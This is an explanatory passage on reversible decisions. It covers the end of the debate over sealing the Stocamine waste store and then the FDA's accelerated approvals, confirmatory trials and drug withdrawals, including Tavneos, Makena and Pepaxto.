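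Opponents object that these calculations cover a thousand years, in a region prone to earthquakes, and rely on barriers of a kind that nobody has installed at such a store. Ineris tried to allow for this with pessimistic assumptions, such as that brine would reach every package. That makes a large error less likely, but nobody can test the barriers for as long as they have to work.

Opponents have a stronger argument in the poor waste records. A load that should never have entered the store caused the fire, so other banned waste may be down there too. The estimate for mercury was wrong by a factor of two, and the estimate for selenium by a factor of more than three. MDPA argued in its application that errors of this size would not change its conclusions much. The judges accepted that the exact contents, and so the toxicity of any polluted brine, remained uncertain, but they found the precautions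 sufficient. Poor records make a leak harder to predict, which favours removal, but they also make the packages more dangerous to handle.

Supporters of removal also point out that the first operation met its target without a major accident. The judges answered that this did not show crews could safely continue. The remaining waste weighs about 17 times as much as the waste that took three years to remove. About three quarters of the packages hold material that does not dissolve, such as asbestos and fly ash, so planners considered taking out only the packages with soluble waste. But these packages are scattered through the store, and crews would have to move nearly everything to reach them. Stocamine could have kept this option open by storing the soluble waste together.

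The region's elected authority asked the court for a compromise in which MDPA would guarantee access to the waste for at least 100 years if it had to stay. The judges refused because a way in would weaken the barriers. As compensation, the government promised €50 million to clean up three other polluted sites in the region when it confirmed the decision to seal in January 2021. The cleanup may protect the aquifer, but, as Bergen warned about compensation in general, it does not make the storage more reversible.

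### How the options narrowed

Block 15 was probably impossible to retrieve from the day of the fire, but the rest of the waste remained retrievable for much longer. In November 2018 BRGM, the French geological survey, concluded that crews working on three fronts could still empty the other blocks, seal the burnt one and close the site in about eight years. Permits and contracts would take another two years. By about 2029, however, the salt would probably have closed tightly around every remaining package. A decision that winter would therefore have left almost no spare time, and the experts set 2022 as the latest date for starting work.

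In January 2019 the government decided against removing more waste. It ordered another study the next month, after local politicians objected, and confirmed its decision two years later. BRGM inspected the mine again in February 2023 and found that the galleries had deteriorated too far for the waste to be removed.

Rock movement set this deadline, but most of the time before it was lost to indecision. By September 2023, experts had produced 134 studies of the site, many of which confirmed earlier findings. The Cour des comptes estimates that closing MDPA will cost about €226 million more than expected in 2014, partly because of these delays. That increase is five times the cost of the partial removal.

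Neglect probably shortened the time as well, though nobody has worked out by how much. Opponents blame MDPA for letting the galleries decay, while the company blames the natural creep of the salt. In its budget document for 2023, MDPA conceded that the waste had not been stored with removal in mind, that the mine had not been maintained to last, and that the older miners had not passed on their skills. The Strasbourg judges found no evidence that the operator had properly carried out the upkeep needed for reversibility, which the 1997 permit required. They called this regrettable but ruled that it made no difference, since they had to judge the plan by the mine's current condition. The neglect therefore favoured sealing, because removal became harder to argue for as the galleries deteriorated.

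Money problems also delayed sealing. The prefect first authorised storing the waste indefinitely in March 2017. In October 2021 an appeal court in Nancy annulled the order, because MDPA had not shown that it had enough money and nobody had reassessed its financial guarantees since 1997. The opponents' victory stopped the sealing, but nobody was preparing to take the waste out, and the salt kept moving. The prefect issued a new order in September 2023. A court in Strasbourg suspended it that November, France's highest administrative court lifted the suspension in February 2024, and the Strasbourg court upheld the order on 17 June 2025.

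Sealing now has its own deadline, because experts doubt that people can work safely in the mine after the end of 2027. The galleries are closing and the two remaining shafts are wearing out. In 2024 MDPA's liquidator said that work would not restart after any interruption of more than ten weeks, which could leave the waste in the mine unsealed. By July 2026 workers had finished eight of the twelve barriers and were building two more, according to DREAL Grand Est's *Commission de suivi de site du 02 juillet 2026* (2026), a progress report to the committee that monitors the site. MDPA then plans to monitor the barriers before filling the shafts. Delays have cut the planned monitoring period from three years to about one, which leaves less time to find a faulty barrier while people can still reach it.

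## Admitting drugs in phases and on provisional evidence

A drug is much easier to withdraw than waste in a salt mine. The manufacturer can stop shipping it within days, and most patients can stop taking it soon afterwards, although some of the injuries it has already caused cannot be undone. Finding out whether to withdraw it is harder. A drug may injure one patient in a thousand, or it may do nothing for an illness that varies so much that doctors cannot tell whether the drug works. Regulators therefore let exposure grow in stages and grant some approvals on condition that better evidence follows.

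### Trial phases and the rule of three

Developers usually test a new drug on people in three phases before they ask for approval. Monitoring continues once the drug is on sale.

| Stage | Typical number of people | Main questions |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | What dose can people tolerate? |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Does the drug seem to work, and at what dose? |
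| Phase 3 | About 300 to 3,000 patients | Does it work better than the alternative, and what are its common side effects? |
| On the market | Thousands to millions of patients | Does it cause rare or slow harms? |

If a drug proves toxic in phase 1, the developer can stop after exposing a few dozen people. In phase 3, researchers usually assign patients at random to the new drug or a comparison treatment, and try to keep patients and doctors from knowing who received which. Approval increases exposure far more than any earlier step. It also ends close monitoring of patients, after which regulators learn of most injuries only if someone suspects the drug and reports the injury.

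Even a large phase 3 trial can miss a rare injury. Suppose a drug injures a proportion p of the people who take it. The chance that n patients all escape injury is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a drug injures a fraction p of patients, the chance that a trial of n patients sees no injuries is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. Statisticians find the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent, and rule out any higher rate with 95 percent confidence. That value is close to 3/n, because e⁻³ is about 0.05, and the approximation is called the rule of three. If none of 3,000 patients suffers the injury, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the drug would injure about 500 of the next 500,000 people who took it.

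To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, a developer would need 30,000 patients with no cases, far more than most trials enrol. The rule is also optimistic because it assumes that trial patients resemble later ones, that the injury appears before the trial ends and that doctors recognise it. A drug that slightly raises the rate of a common illness, such as heart attacks, is even harder to detect, because some patients in both groups would have fallen ill anyway.

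### How accelerated approval works

Rare harms can appear late under any system of approval. Accelerated approval, a route that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used since 1992, also postpones proof that a drug helps patients. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, trace the route to the AIDS epidemic, when people with HIV were dying while they waited for drugs to pass the usual trials. The route let the FDA judge an HIV drug by its effect on the immune cells that the virus destroys, without waiting to see whether fewer patients died.

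A drug qualifies for accelerated approval only if it treats a serious condition, generally one with few good treatments. The developer first shows that the drug improves a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for what patients care about. The FDA then decides whether that improvement is "reasonably likely" to predict a clinical benefit, meaning that patients feel better, function better or live longer. If so, it approves the drug, and doctors can prescribe it. The developer must then run a confirmatory trial to show the benefit itself. If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the accelerated approval into a traditional one. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval, though companies usually give it up when the FDA asks.

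The cancer drug Keytruda went through these steps quickly. The FDA granted it accelerated approval for advanced melanoma in 2014 and full approval in 2015. Its manufacturer, Merck, says accelerated approval got the drug to patients about three years sooner.

Until the confirmatory trial is complete, the evidence that a drug benefits patients depends on the surrogate. To validate a surrogate, researchers have to show that when a treatment changes it, the outcome changes too. Correlation is not enough. Smokers, for example, have stained fingers and high rates of lung cancer, but cleaning their fingers would not lower their risk of cancer. Researchers have validated LDL cholesterol as a surrogate for heart disease, so the FDA accepts a reduction in it as grounds for traditional approval. Accelerated approval allows surrogates with weaker support.

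The FDA can also accept a very small change in the surrogate. In 2016 it approved Exondys 51, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease in which children lack the muscle protein dystrophin. Key FDA staff thought a dystrophin level of at least 10 percent of normal would be reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Patients in the trials had reached less than 1 percent, and they had not improved on a six-minute walk test.

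Surrogates are chosen to predict benefit, so they give little warning of harm. A drug can shrink tumours and still shorten lives if its side effects are severe enough. During a confirmatory trial, a safety board can review early results and stop the trial if the side effects seem too severe. Kaltenboeck and colleagues point out that no such board monitors patients who take the same drug on prescription.

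### How approval gets in the way of the trial

Trial enrolment tends to fall once a drug is approved and on sale, because doctors can then prescribe it. Before approval, a patient who wants the drug may have to join a trial and accept the chance of being in the comparison group.

Starting a trial before a drug is approved can make enrolment much faster. Suppose a trial needs 600 patients and recruits 30 a month, so enrolment takes 20 months. If approval cuts recruitment to 6 a month, a trial that starts after approval needs 100 months to enrol its patients. A trial that has already enrolled half its patients at approval needs another 50 months.

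Access to the drug can also spoil a fully enrolled trial. Many cancer trials let patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their tumours grow. This helps those patients if the drug works, but both groups then take it, which shrinks any difference in survival between them.

These problems weaken the argument that the evidence gained from a reversible release justifies it. Ordinary prescribing produces reports of injuries but much less evidence of benefit, because doctors do not assign patients to treatments at random and rarely know how the same patients would have fared without the drug.

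Under a long-standing FDA regulation, confirmatory studies were usually supposed to be under way at approval. Yet NPR's *Drugmakers are slow to prove medicines that got a fast track* (2023) found four that had not started more than ten years later. Gregg Gonsalves, a Yale professor who had campaigned for faster approval of AIDS drugs in the 1980s, told NPR that the original bargain was broken. Companies could sell drugs and patients could take them sooner, in return for proof that the drugs worked, but that proof often came late or not at all.

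RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, reported a broader count by Anjali Deshmukh and colleagues. Of 177 follow-up trials for accelerated approvals granted between 2012 and mid-2021, 54 percent had missed their due date. Another analysis reported by RAPS found that companies had completed 76 of 88 required or promised trials of drugs approved from 2016 to 2023. This result is more reassuring but compatible with the first, because the second analysis covered all kinds of approval and counted finished trials whether or not they were on time. Until a late trial finishes, patients are still taking an unproven drug.

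### The 2022 reform

Congress acted after a dispute over Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug. The FDA's advisers had voted against traditional approval, but in 2021 the agency gave the drug accelerated approval, and three of the advisers resigned.

The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, passed in late 2022, lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way when it grants accelerated approval. The FDA later said in guidance that a trial counts as under way if it has begun enrolling patients, has a realistic completion date and is making enough progress to meet it. The law also requires companies to report on their trials every 180 days instead of once a year, and gives the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing these approvals.

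For cancer drugs, the FDA also encourages companies to use one randomised trial to support both accelerated and full approval. An early result, such as tumour shrinkage, can support accelerated approval while researchers keep following the same patients to see how long they live. Such a trial can enrol most of its patients before the drug goes on sale, though patients may still switch treatments.

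The requirement is hardest to meet for very rare diseases. In September 2025 the FDA granted accelerated approval to Forzinity for Barth syndrome, an inherited disorder that weakens the heart and affects fewer than 150 people in the United States. The manufacturer had planned to pay for its confirmatory trials by selling a priority review voucher, a right to faster review of another drug, but it would receive the voucher only on approval. The FDA approved the drug first and required trial enrolment to begin in early 2026. A small company like this one may be unable to afford the trial without approval, so strictly requiring the trial to start first could prevent both.

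Decisions on cancer drugs have become faster. In an analysis that Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite, the average time from accelerated to full approval fell from 4.3 years in 1992–2013 to 2.3 years in 2014–2024, and the average time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years to 3.2. The reform cannot explain most of this, because it came near the end of the second period. The recent averages may be too low, since the slowest cases have not finished. Starting trials earlier probably helped. Drugmakers interviewed for the 2026 report largely agreed that starting before approval improves enrolment, but the averages do not separate trials that started early from those that started late.

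### What confirmatory trials find

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, JAMA, 2024) includes 46 indications, or uses of a drug for a particular disease, with more than five years of follow-up. The FDA had converted 63 percent to regular approval, 22 percent had been withdrawn and 15 percent were still unresolved. Only 43 percent had shown a clinical benefit, defined as longer survival or better quality of life.

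The FDA converted 29 indications to regular approval, but only 20 had shown a benefit, so at least nine were converted without showing one. This can happen because the FDA may accept another surrogate as confirmation. A common one is progression-free survival, the time before a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies, but drugs that lengthen it do not always lengthen life.

A drug may help patients even if its trial shows no survival benefit. The trial may have been too small, or too many patients in the comparison group may have switched to the drug. Companies also sometimes run the confirmatory trial in patients at an earlier stage of the disease, who live longer, so a difference in survival takes longer to appear. But some drugs that delayed tumour growth have shortened patients' lives, most often when the delay was small or the drug was very toxic. Conversion to regular approval is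 therefore a poor measure of how many drugs helped.

According to the 2026 report, half of the accelerated approvals granted across all diseases from 1992 to 2021 were converted to regular approval, in a median of 3.2 years. The report also shows that withdrawals of cancer indications rose from six between 1999 and 2021 to 25 since then. The FDA began a systematic review of unconfirmed cancer approvals in 2021 and pressed companies to give up those that had failed, so the increase need not mean that recent drugs are worse.

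Progress has been slower outside cancer. Sarepta still sells its drug Exondys 51 despite missing the deadline for confirmatory data. In November 2025 the company published trial results for two similar drugs. After 96 weeks, patients taking them were not significantly better at climbing stairs than those taking a placebo. Sarepta plans to seek full approval for both anyway. An accelerated approval continues unless somebody ends it, whereas its European counterpart expires after a year unless renewed.

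### Tavneos

Required studies also run late after ordinary approvals. On 7 October 2021, the FDA approved Tavneos (avacopan) for a severe form of vasculitis, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks small blood vessels. The approval was ordinary rather than accelerated because the main trial, ADVOCATE, had measured remission of the disease itself. About half of the trial's 331 patients took Tavneos.

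*The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that FDA reviewers had argued against approval, partly because the company had supplied only "limited safety data". The agency's 18 outside advisers were split. The official who recommended approval thought some flexibility was justified because the disease was rare and had few treatments. The FDA required a further safety study of 300 patients, covering liver injury among other harms.

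Four years later, the study had enrolled 21 patients. At that pace, it would need about another 50 years to finish enrolling. By the rule of three, finding no cases of an injury in 300 patients would rule out a rate above 1 in 100, while finding none in 21 patients could not rule out even a rate of 1 in 8.

Meanwhile, doctors were reporting liver injuries in patients outside the study. The FDA's withdrawal notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists 76 cases up to October 2024 in which Tavneos was a possible or probable cause. Fifty-four involved a hospital stay, and eight patients died. Seven patients had vanishing bile duct syndrome, a serious liver condition that nobody had expected when the drug was approved. Case reports cannot establish how common an injury is, because doctors report only some cases. A completed study could have given a better estimate.

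The FDA learned of a separate problem through a lawsuit. Shareholders had sued ChemoCentryx, the company that developed Tavneos and that Amgen bought in 2022. In May 2025 the shareholders' lawyers filed an expert report on how ChemoCentryx had handled the ADVOCATE data.

The first analysis, in November 2019, had failed to show that Tavneos was better at keeping patients in remission for a year. Its p-value, the chance of a difference at least that large if the drug had no effect, was 0.10, above the usual limit of 0.05. Company staff who knew which treatment each patient had received then picked nine patients for reassessment. The assessor changed the results of five patients on Tavneos to sustained remission, and the p-value fell to 0.013. ChemoCentryx sent the FDA the second analysis without disclosing the first.

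Amgen confirmed these main facts but maintained that the reassessments had corrected errors. The FDA replied that staff had looked for errors only after seeing a disappointing result, and mainly in patients for whom a correction would make the drug look better. It also rejected a new, independent assessment of the same data, because each further analysis makes a favourable result by chance more likely.

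The FDA asked Amgen to withdraw Tavneos voluntarily on 16 January 2026, and Amgen refused twelve days later, according to Fierce Pharma's *Amgen resists FDA request to pull rare disease drug Tavneos*. In April the FDA proposed to withdraw the approval itself, citing the lack of good evidence that the drug works and the untrue statements in the application. US law entitles the company to an opportunity for a hearing before any withdrawal. On 23 July, Amgen (2026) submitted data to support its request for a hearing, arguing that patients have few other treatments and need to reduce their use of steroids, which are themselves toxic. The FDA was still considering the withdrawal at the end of August, according to Wexler's *UK advocates prepare for potential withdrawal of AAV therapy*, and it had announced no decision by November.

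Tavneos remained on sale during these proceedings. Amgen (2026) reported that sales in the second quarter of 2026, when the FDA proposed the withdrawal, rose 36 percent from a year earlier to $150 million because of higher volume. The company therefore had a strong financial reason to contest the withdrawal, whatever the merits of its scientific case.

Other regulators finished sooner. The European Union revoked its authorisation of Tavneos in early August, according to *Tavneos trial flagged for 'serious breaches' of protocol* (Kansteiner, 2026). Canada followed in November with a gradual withdrawal, which Health Canada describes in *TAVNEOS (avacopan)*. Doctors there should not start new patients on the drug, but existing patients can get it until 22 May 2027 while they move to other treatments. This avoids interrupting their care abruptly, but leaves them at risk of liver injury for six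 more months.

### What earlier access is worth

Waiting for full proof also shortens some patients' lives. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that accelerated approval of cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life across 911,000 patients by 2022. That averages about three and a half months per patient, though probably some gained much more and many gained nothing. Any such estimate depends on how long the patients would have lived without early access, which nobody can observe.

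Patients given a drug that does not work suffer its side effects and may lose time they could have spent on a better treatment. They or their insurers also pay for it; Aduhelm, for example, initially cost $56,000 a year. The gains from drugs like Keytruda are real, but a count of life-years gained from successful drugs would leave out these losses.

Some reformers would go further and approve drugs on evidence of safety alone. The drugmakers, insurers and patient groups consulted for the 2026 report all rejected this. Insurers might not have to cover such drugs, so only patients who could afford them would get them, and companies would have little reason to find out whether the drugs worked.

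Withdrawing failed drugs faster would preserve more of the benefit. If a failed drug has the same number of users each year, cutting its time on the market from 9.5 years to 3.2 would prevent two thirds of the exposure. Patients would still get effective drugs just as early.

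## Withdrawing a drug when the confirmatory trial fails

Companies seldom appeal against a proposal to withdraw an accelerated approval, and only three had done so by April 2026, according to Kaltenboeck and colleagues. Those cases show how long a determined company can keep its approval once the evidence no longer supports the drug.

### The steps of a withdrawal

A withdrawal usually begins when the company learns that its trial has missed its main goal. The company sends the first results to the FDA, and the two discuss what to do. If the agency thinks the approval should end, it asks the company to request withdrawal. A company that agrees gives up its right to appeal. If the drug has other approved uses, the company removes only the failed use from the label, the official prescribing information. Otherwise the whole approval ends, and nobody may lawfully ship the drug across state lines.

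If the company refuses to withdraw the drug voluntarily, the FDA's drug centre, which approved it, formally proposes withdrawing the approval. The centre usually argues that the trial failed to confirm a benefit, or that the evidence as a whole no longer shows the drug to be safe and effective. Either ground allows the FDA to withdraw the approval, but the law doesn't require it to. A company can therefore admit that its trial failed and still argue for keeping the drug on sale. It appeals to the FDA commissioner, who decides the case or appoints another senior official to do so.

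Until the end of 2022, a company could demand a public hearing attended by a panel of outside advisers. The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act replaced the hearing with a written appeal and a meeting. The FDA must also invite public comments, but it has to consult outside advisers only if the company asks and no panel has already considered the matter. The law saves time by cutting out steps, but Tobolowsky and Butler (2024) point out in *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval* that it sets no deadlines for the steps that remain.

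| Drug and use | Accelerated approval | Formal proposal | Final decision | Proposal to decision | On US sale during the appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avastin, breast cancer | February 2008 | December 2010 | November 2011 | 11 months | Yes |
| Makena, preterm birth | February 2011 | October 2020 | April 2023 | 30 months | Yes |
| Pepaxto, multiple myeloma | February 2021 | July 2023 | February 2024 | 7 months | No |

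The FDA approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer because it delayed tumour growth, although patients did not live longer. Four later trials failed to confirm a benefit. Genentech, the manufacturer, argued that the approval should continue while it was uncertain whether the drug helped. Under that rule, a company could keep a failed drug on sale for years by starting one new trial after another. The commissioner replied that withdrawal was the "essential counterpart" to accelerated approval. The FDA had accepted the risk of approving some useless drugs only because it expected to remove them later.

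### Makena

Makena is a synthetic hormone that doctors injected once a week into pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. The FDA approved it in February 2011 after a trial in which women who received it were less likely to give birth before 37 weeks. That trial was too limited to show whether the babies were healthier, so the FDA required a second trial, PROLONG, to find out.

PROLONG, which reported its results in 2019, enrolled 1,708 women, almost four times as many as the first trial. Women who received Makena were no less likely to give birth before 35 weeks, and their babies did no better. The trial had failed to reproduce even the effect on early birth that was the basis for the drug's approval. That autumn, outside advisers voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal, and the FDA formally proposed it on 5 October 2020.

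Covis Pharma, which acquired Makena soon afterwards, acknowledged that PROLONG had not confirmed a benefit but disputed the conclusions drawn from that result. *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023) sets out both sides' arguments. PROLONG had recruited most of its patients outside the United States, and Covis said they were at lower risk than the American women in the first trial. A smaller share of the placebo group gave birth early than in the first trial, which made any effect of the drug harder to detect.

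FDA staff answered that the rate of early births in the placebo group was within the normal range for American women with the same history. They had also looked for signs that the drug worked better in Black women or in women at higher risk, and had found none in either trial. One adviser added that having too few early births would have mattered if the results had tended to favour Makena, but they had not.

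Covis then used a new measure of success and identified 87 women in PROLONG, about 5 percent of the total, who seemed to benefit. It offered to restrict the label to women like them while it ran another trial. As with the reanalysis of the Tavneos data, the result could have arisen by chance, and Covis itself described the analysis as a source of hypotheses.

Covis also argued that withdrawal would leave Black women in the United States, among whom preterm birth is especially common, with no approved treatment. It said pharmacies might go back to mixing the hormone themselves, under looser manufacturing standards. It presented surveys suggesting that a new trial would be easier to run if Makena stayed on the market. The patient representative on the advisory panel disagreed. She said that if the drug were on sale, she would find a way to get it rather than join a trial and risk receiving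 the placebo.

In October 2022 the panel voted 15 to 0 that PROLONG had not confirmed a benefit for babies, and 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the evidence did not show that Makena was effective against preterm birth. It then voted 14 to 1 against leaving the drug on the market during another trial. Several members stressed that nobody had proved Makena useless, and one said they were back at "square zero", as if the drug had never been studied.

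The case therefore depended on who had to resolve this doubt. A company seeking approval has to show that its drug works, but Covis was in effect asking the FDA to show that Makena did not work in anyone, which no trial could do. Witten recommended withdrawal because the drug had known risks, such as blood clots, and no demonstrated benefit to justify them.

The FDA took ten months to grant the three-day hearing and another fourteen to prepare for it, while the two sides argued over documents and procedure. Witten reported in January 2023. In March, Covis agreed to withdraw Makena if women could finish their treatment and existing stocks could run out, according to BioPharma Dive.

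The FDA's commissioner and chief scientist refused to delay, and on 6 April they withdrew Makena and its generic versions with immediate effect, though they allowed the drug centre to let women complete their treatment. The FDA acknowledged that a supply of the drug had already been distributed, and women could still get the hormone from pharmacies that mixed it themselves.

### Pepaxto

Pepaxto was the first drug to go through the new procedure. The FDA had approved it on 26 February 2021 for patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, who had already tried at least four treatments. The approval was based on 97 patients, 24 percent of whom had responded, with no comparison group. Ten weeks after the approval, the manufacturer, Oncopeptides, sent the FDA the first results of its confirmatory trial, OCEAN.

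The 495 patients in OCEAN received either Pepaxto or an established drug, each with a steroid. Median survival was 19.7 months on Pepaxto and 25.0 months on the established drug, according to the FDA's *Final Decision on the Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Pepaxto* (2024). This difference could have arisen by chance, but a smaller gap remained after nearly three years of follow-up. The trial also narrowly failed to show that Pepaxto delayed the cancer's growth, with a p-value of 0.064. Oncopeptides then reclassified 29 patients in the comparison group as having got worse, which lowered the p-value to 0.032. The FDA gave the new result little weight because the reclassification departed from the agreed analysis plan and patients on Pepaxto still died sooner.

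In October 2021 Oncopeptides stopped selling Pepaxto in the United States and asked the FDA to withdraw the approval. The agency cancelled a meeting of its advisers. Three months later the company took back its request, so the FDA had to schedule the meeting again. The advisers voted 14 to 2 against the drug in September 2022, and the FDA formally proposed withdrawing the approval in July 2023.

The final decision came 231 days after the proposal but 33 months after the first OCEAN results, so the 231 days understate how long the process took. They also exclude the advisers' vote, which came before the proposal, whereas Makena's 30 months include its second vote.

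The new procedure did save time. Oncopeptides got a two-hour online meeting 87 days after the proposal, while Makena's manufacturer waited two years for its hearing. In Pink Sheet's *New accelerated approval withdrawal process more streamlined, Marks says*, Peter Marks, the FDA official who decided the case, credited the clearer structure, saying everyone had known what to do and when. The slowest step was his decision, which took 144 of the 231 days from proposal to ruling.

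### Zepzelca and Krazati

A voluntary withdrawal can be much quicker. The FDA approved Zepzelca in June 2020 for small cell lung cancer that had spread and had grown despite platinum chemotherapy. Its confirmatory trial, LAGOON, randomly assigned 724 patients to Zepzelca alone, a lower dose of Zepzelca with the chemotherapy drug irinotecan, or ordinary chemotherapy. Jazz Pharmaceuticals (2026), which sells the drug in the United States, announced on 12 June 2026 that the trial had failed. Median survival was 8.7 months on Zepzelca alone, 10.9 months on the combination and 10.7 months on ordinary chemotherapy.

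Jazz said on 3 August that it would ask the FDA to remove this use from the label. The FDA withdrew the approval on 30 September, 110 days after the announcement (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*).

Some patients might still have preferred Zepzelca. Treatment caused severe side effects in 35 percent of those who took it alone, compared with 64 percent of those on chemotherapy. The drug remains on sale for another use, so doctors can still prescribe it "off label", for a purpose the FDA has not approved, though insurers may be less willing to pay for it.

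The FDA removed another cancer indication on 1 September 2026. It had approved Krazati (adagrasib) with cetuximab in June 2024 for colorectal cancers with a particular mutation, after tumours shrank in 34 percent of patients in a trial with no comparison group. The confirmatory trial, KRYSTAL-10, compared the combination with chemotherapy in 461 patients. OncLive's *FDA Withdraws Indication for Adagrasib Plus Cetuximab* (2026) reports that tumours shrank in 47 percent of patients on the combination and 16 percent on chemotherapy, but median survival was almost identical, at 21.6 and 21.7 months.

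KRYSTAL-10 shows how poorly tumour shrinkage can predict survival, since patients did not clearly live longer even though the response rate was three times as high. However, the trial's patients had tried only one earlier line of chemotherapy, while the approval covered people who had already used all three standard chemotherapy drugs.

### Ocaliva and Elevidys

Regulators find it harder to act when the evidence conflicts. The FDA gave Ocaliva accelerated approval in 2016 for primary biliary cholangitis, a disease that slowly destroys the bile ducts. In the confirmatory trial, patients on the drug did no better on a combined measure that included death and liver transplants. A comparison with untreated patients outside the trial suggested a benefit, but such patients may differ from trial patients in ways that affect survival. Some people taking the drug also suffered serious liver injuries.

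European and American regulators handled Ocaliva differently. On 28 June 2024 the European Medicines Agency concluded that the drug should lose its authorisation. Advanz Pharma, which sold it in Europe, went to court and won a temporary suspension of the revocation in September. The court refused to extend the suspension in November, and the revocation took effect immediately, according to BioWorld.

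In the United States, the FDA's advisers voted that the trial data did not support full approval, and the agency refused to grant it but left the accelerated approval in place while it considered more data. In 2025 it found further safety problems and asked the manufacturer, Intercept, to withdraw the drug, which Intercept did. American patients therefore still had access to the drug, and were still exposed to its risk of liver damage, after Europeans had lost access.

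Elevidys is a $3.2 million gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, the muscle-wasting disease that Exondys 51 also treats. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2023 for young children who could still walk. In the confirmatory trial, treated children improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point movement scale and those on placebo by 1.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some secondary measures, such as the time a child took to stand up, looked better, and many parents thought these gains mattered. The FDA then granted full approval for patients who could walk and extended accelerated approval to those who could not.

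After several patients died of acute liver failure, new leaders at the FDA demanded that the manufacturer, Sarepta, stop shipping the drug. They did not use the formal withdrawal procedure. Parents campaigned to get the drug back, and the agency then allowed treatment to resume for patients who could still walk.

A formal withdrawal would probably have taken months, which is a long time when patients are dying. But Kaltenboeck and colleagues note that the usual procedure gives families and doctors a chance to comment and to prepare for losing a drug. The FDA skipped that procedure, so it faced their objections only after it had acted. An emergency stop followed by a quick hearing might have let the agency act quickly and still hear from families and doctors, provided it had decided beforehand what evidence would justify resuming treatment.

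### The record since 2011

The FDA's *Withdrawn* list of cancer approvals had 31 entries in May 2026. By the dates on the list, six withdrawals took effect from 2011 to 2013, none from 2014 to 2019, two in 2020 and 23 from 2021 to 2024. Kaltenboeck and colleagues' split of six up to 2021 and 25 since then is therefore only approximate. Adding Krazati and Zepzelca brings the total to at least 33.

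The 2022 reform cannot explain most of this increase, because 14 of the 23 withdrawals between 2021 and 2024 took effect before Congress passed it. Pink Sheet's *Two Years In US Accelerated Approval Withdrawals* counted 20 uses that companies had given up voluntarily since December 2020, most of them under pressure from the FDA's cancer office, which could apply that pressure without a new law.

*Trends in time to withdrawal and full approval* (Jenei, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) reports the fall in time to withdrawal from 9.5 years to 3.2. It measures from the date of approval, so its figures include the wait for the trial as well as the delay after the trial failed. Zepzelca had been on the market for the use that was later withdrawn for six years before the LAGOON announcement, and the withdrawal then took less than four months. An instant withdrawal would have shortened the drug's total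 time on the market for that use by only about 5 percent. By contrast, about four of Makena's twelve years on the market came after the results of PROLONG.

### How much patients used these drugs

In a study reported by RAPS, Ravi Parikh and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania measured how widely doctors used drugs that later failed. They studied 4,342 patients with five kinds of cancer for which the FDA had approved Tecentriq, Keytruda or Opdivo and later withdrawn the approval. A median of 46 months passed between approval and withdrawal. In that time, doctors chose one of these drugs in 1,361 cases, or 26 percent of the times they started a treatment.

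Use of the drugs fell well before the FDA acted. Doctors chose them for 35.5 percent of new treatments before the negative trial results were published, and for 15.7 percent between publication and withdrawal. In small cell lung cancer, the share dropped from 21 percent to 2.5 percent. In stomach cancer, it fell only from 71 percent to 39 percent, which means many stomach cancer patients were still starting a drug that had failed its trial.

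Catherine Hwang and colleagues found a similar pattern in insurance records covering 762,752 patients, according to The ASCO Post's *Patterns in Oncology Drug Use After Accelerated Approval Is Withdrawn*. They studied four uses of three cancer drugs that stayed on sale for other purposes. Use rose after approval and fell once the companies reported negative results, although doctors could still prescribe the drugs. Withdrawal came 1 to 47 months after those results. The researchers suggest that doctors responded to the evidence or that insurers stopped paying, but they could not tell which from their data.

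The response may be weaker outside cancer. Covis reported that use of Makena had fallen by 45 percent since PROLONG. Doctors had no other approved drug to offer these women, whereas most cancer patients could switch to another treatment.

These results suggest that publishing a failed trial quickly prevents much of the harm, even if the legal process is slow. Withdrawal is still needed because some doctors miss the news or distrust it, and a patient may reasonably assume that a drug with FDA approval works.

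### What withdrawal cannot undo

Patients receive gene therapies such as Elevidys in a single infusion, so withdrawing one does nothing for those already treated. Doctors had given Elevidys to nearly 1,000 people.

Ordinary pills can also do permanent damage. Tazverik, a cancer drug with accelerated approval for a rare sarcoma and a type of lymphoma, already carried a known 1.7 percent risk of causing new blood cancers. In a later lymphoma trial, 18 of the 318 patients who took it developed one, and three of the 18 died. No one in the control group developed one. The manufacturer, Ipsen, stopped treatment in the trial and withdrew the drug from the US market in 2026, but the FDA does not expect these illnesses to be reversible. Some appeared only after patients had stopped taking the drug, so more cases may follow.

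A drug can also make later treatments harder to tolerate. Pepaxto suppresses the bone marrow, and the FDA thought this might explain the shorter survival in OCEAN, because weakened patients could not tolerate enough of their next treatment. If so, part of the harm was the loss of later treatment options, which stopping the drug would not necessarily restore.

An ineffective drug can hold up research as well as waste patients' and insurers' money. Witten thought keeping one on the market could discourage companies from developing others for the same condition. For twelve years, Makena was the only approved treatment for preventing preterm birth, and when it left the market there was nothing to replace it. Nobody can say what researchers would have found without it.

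### Which companies give way

A company should find it easier to give up one use of a drug if it can keep selling the drug for others. It keeps the revenue from those other uses and avoids a fight with the agency that will judge its next application. Mezher (2021), in *Industry-wide accelerated approval review yields four withdrawals*, describes how Bristol Myers Squibb, AstraZeneca, Merck and Roche each gave up a use during the FDA's review of unconfirmed cancer approvals. All four kept selling the drugs for other cancers, which fits this explanation.

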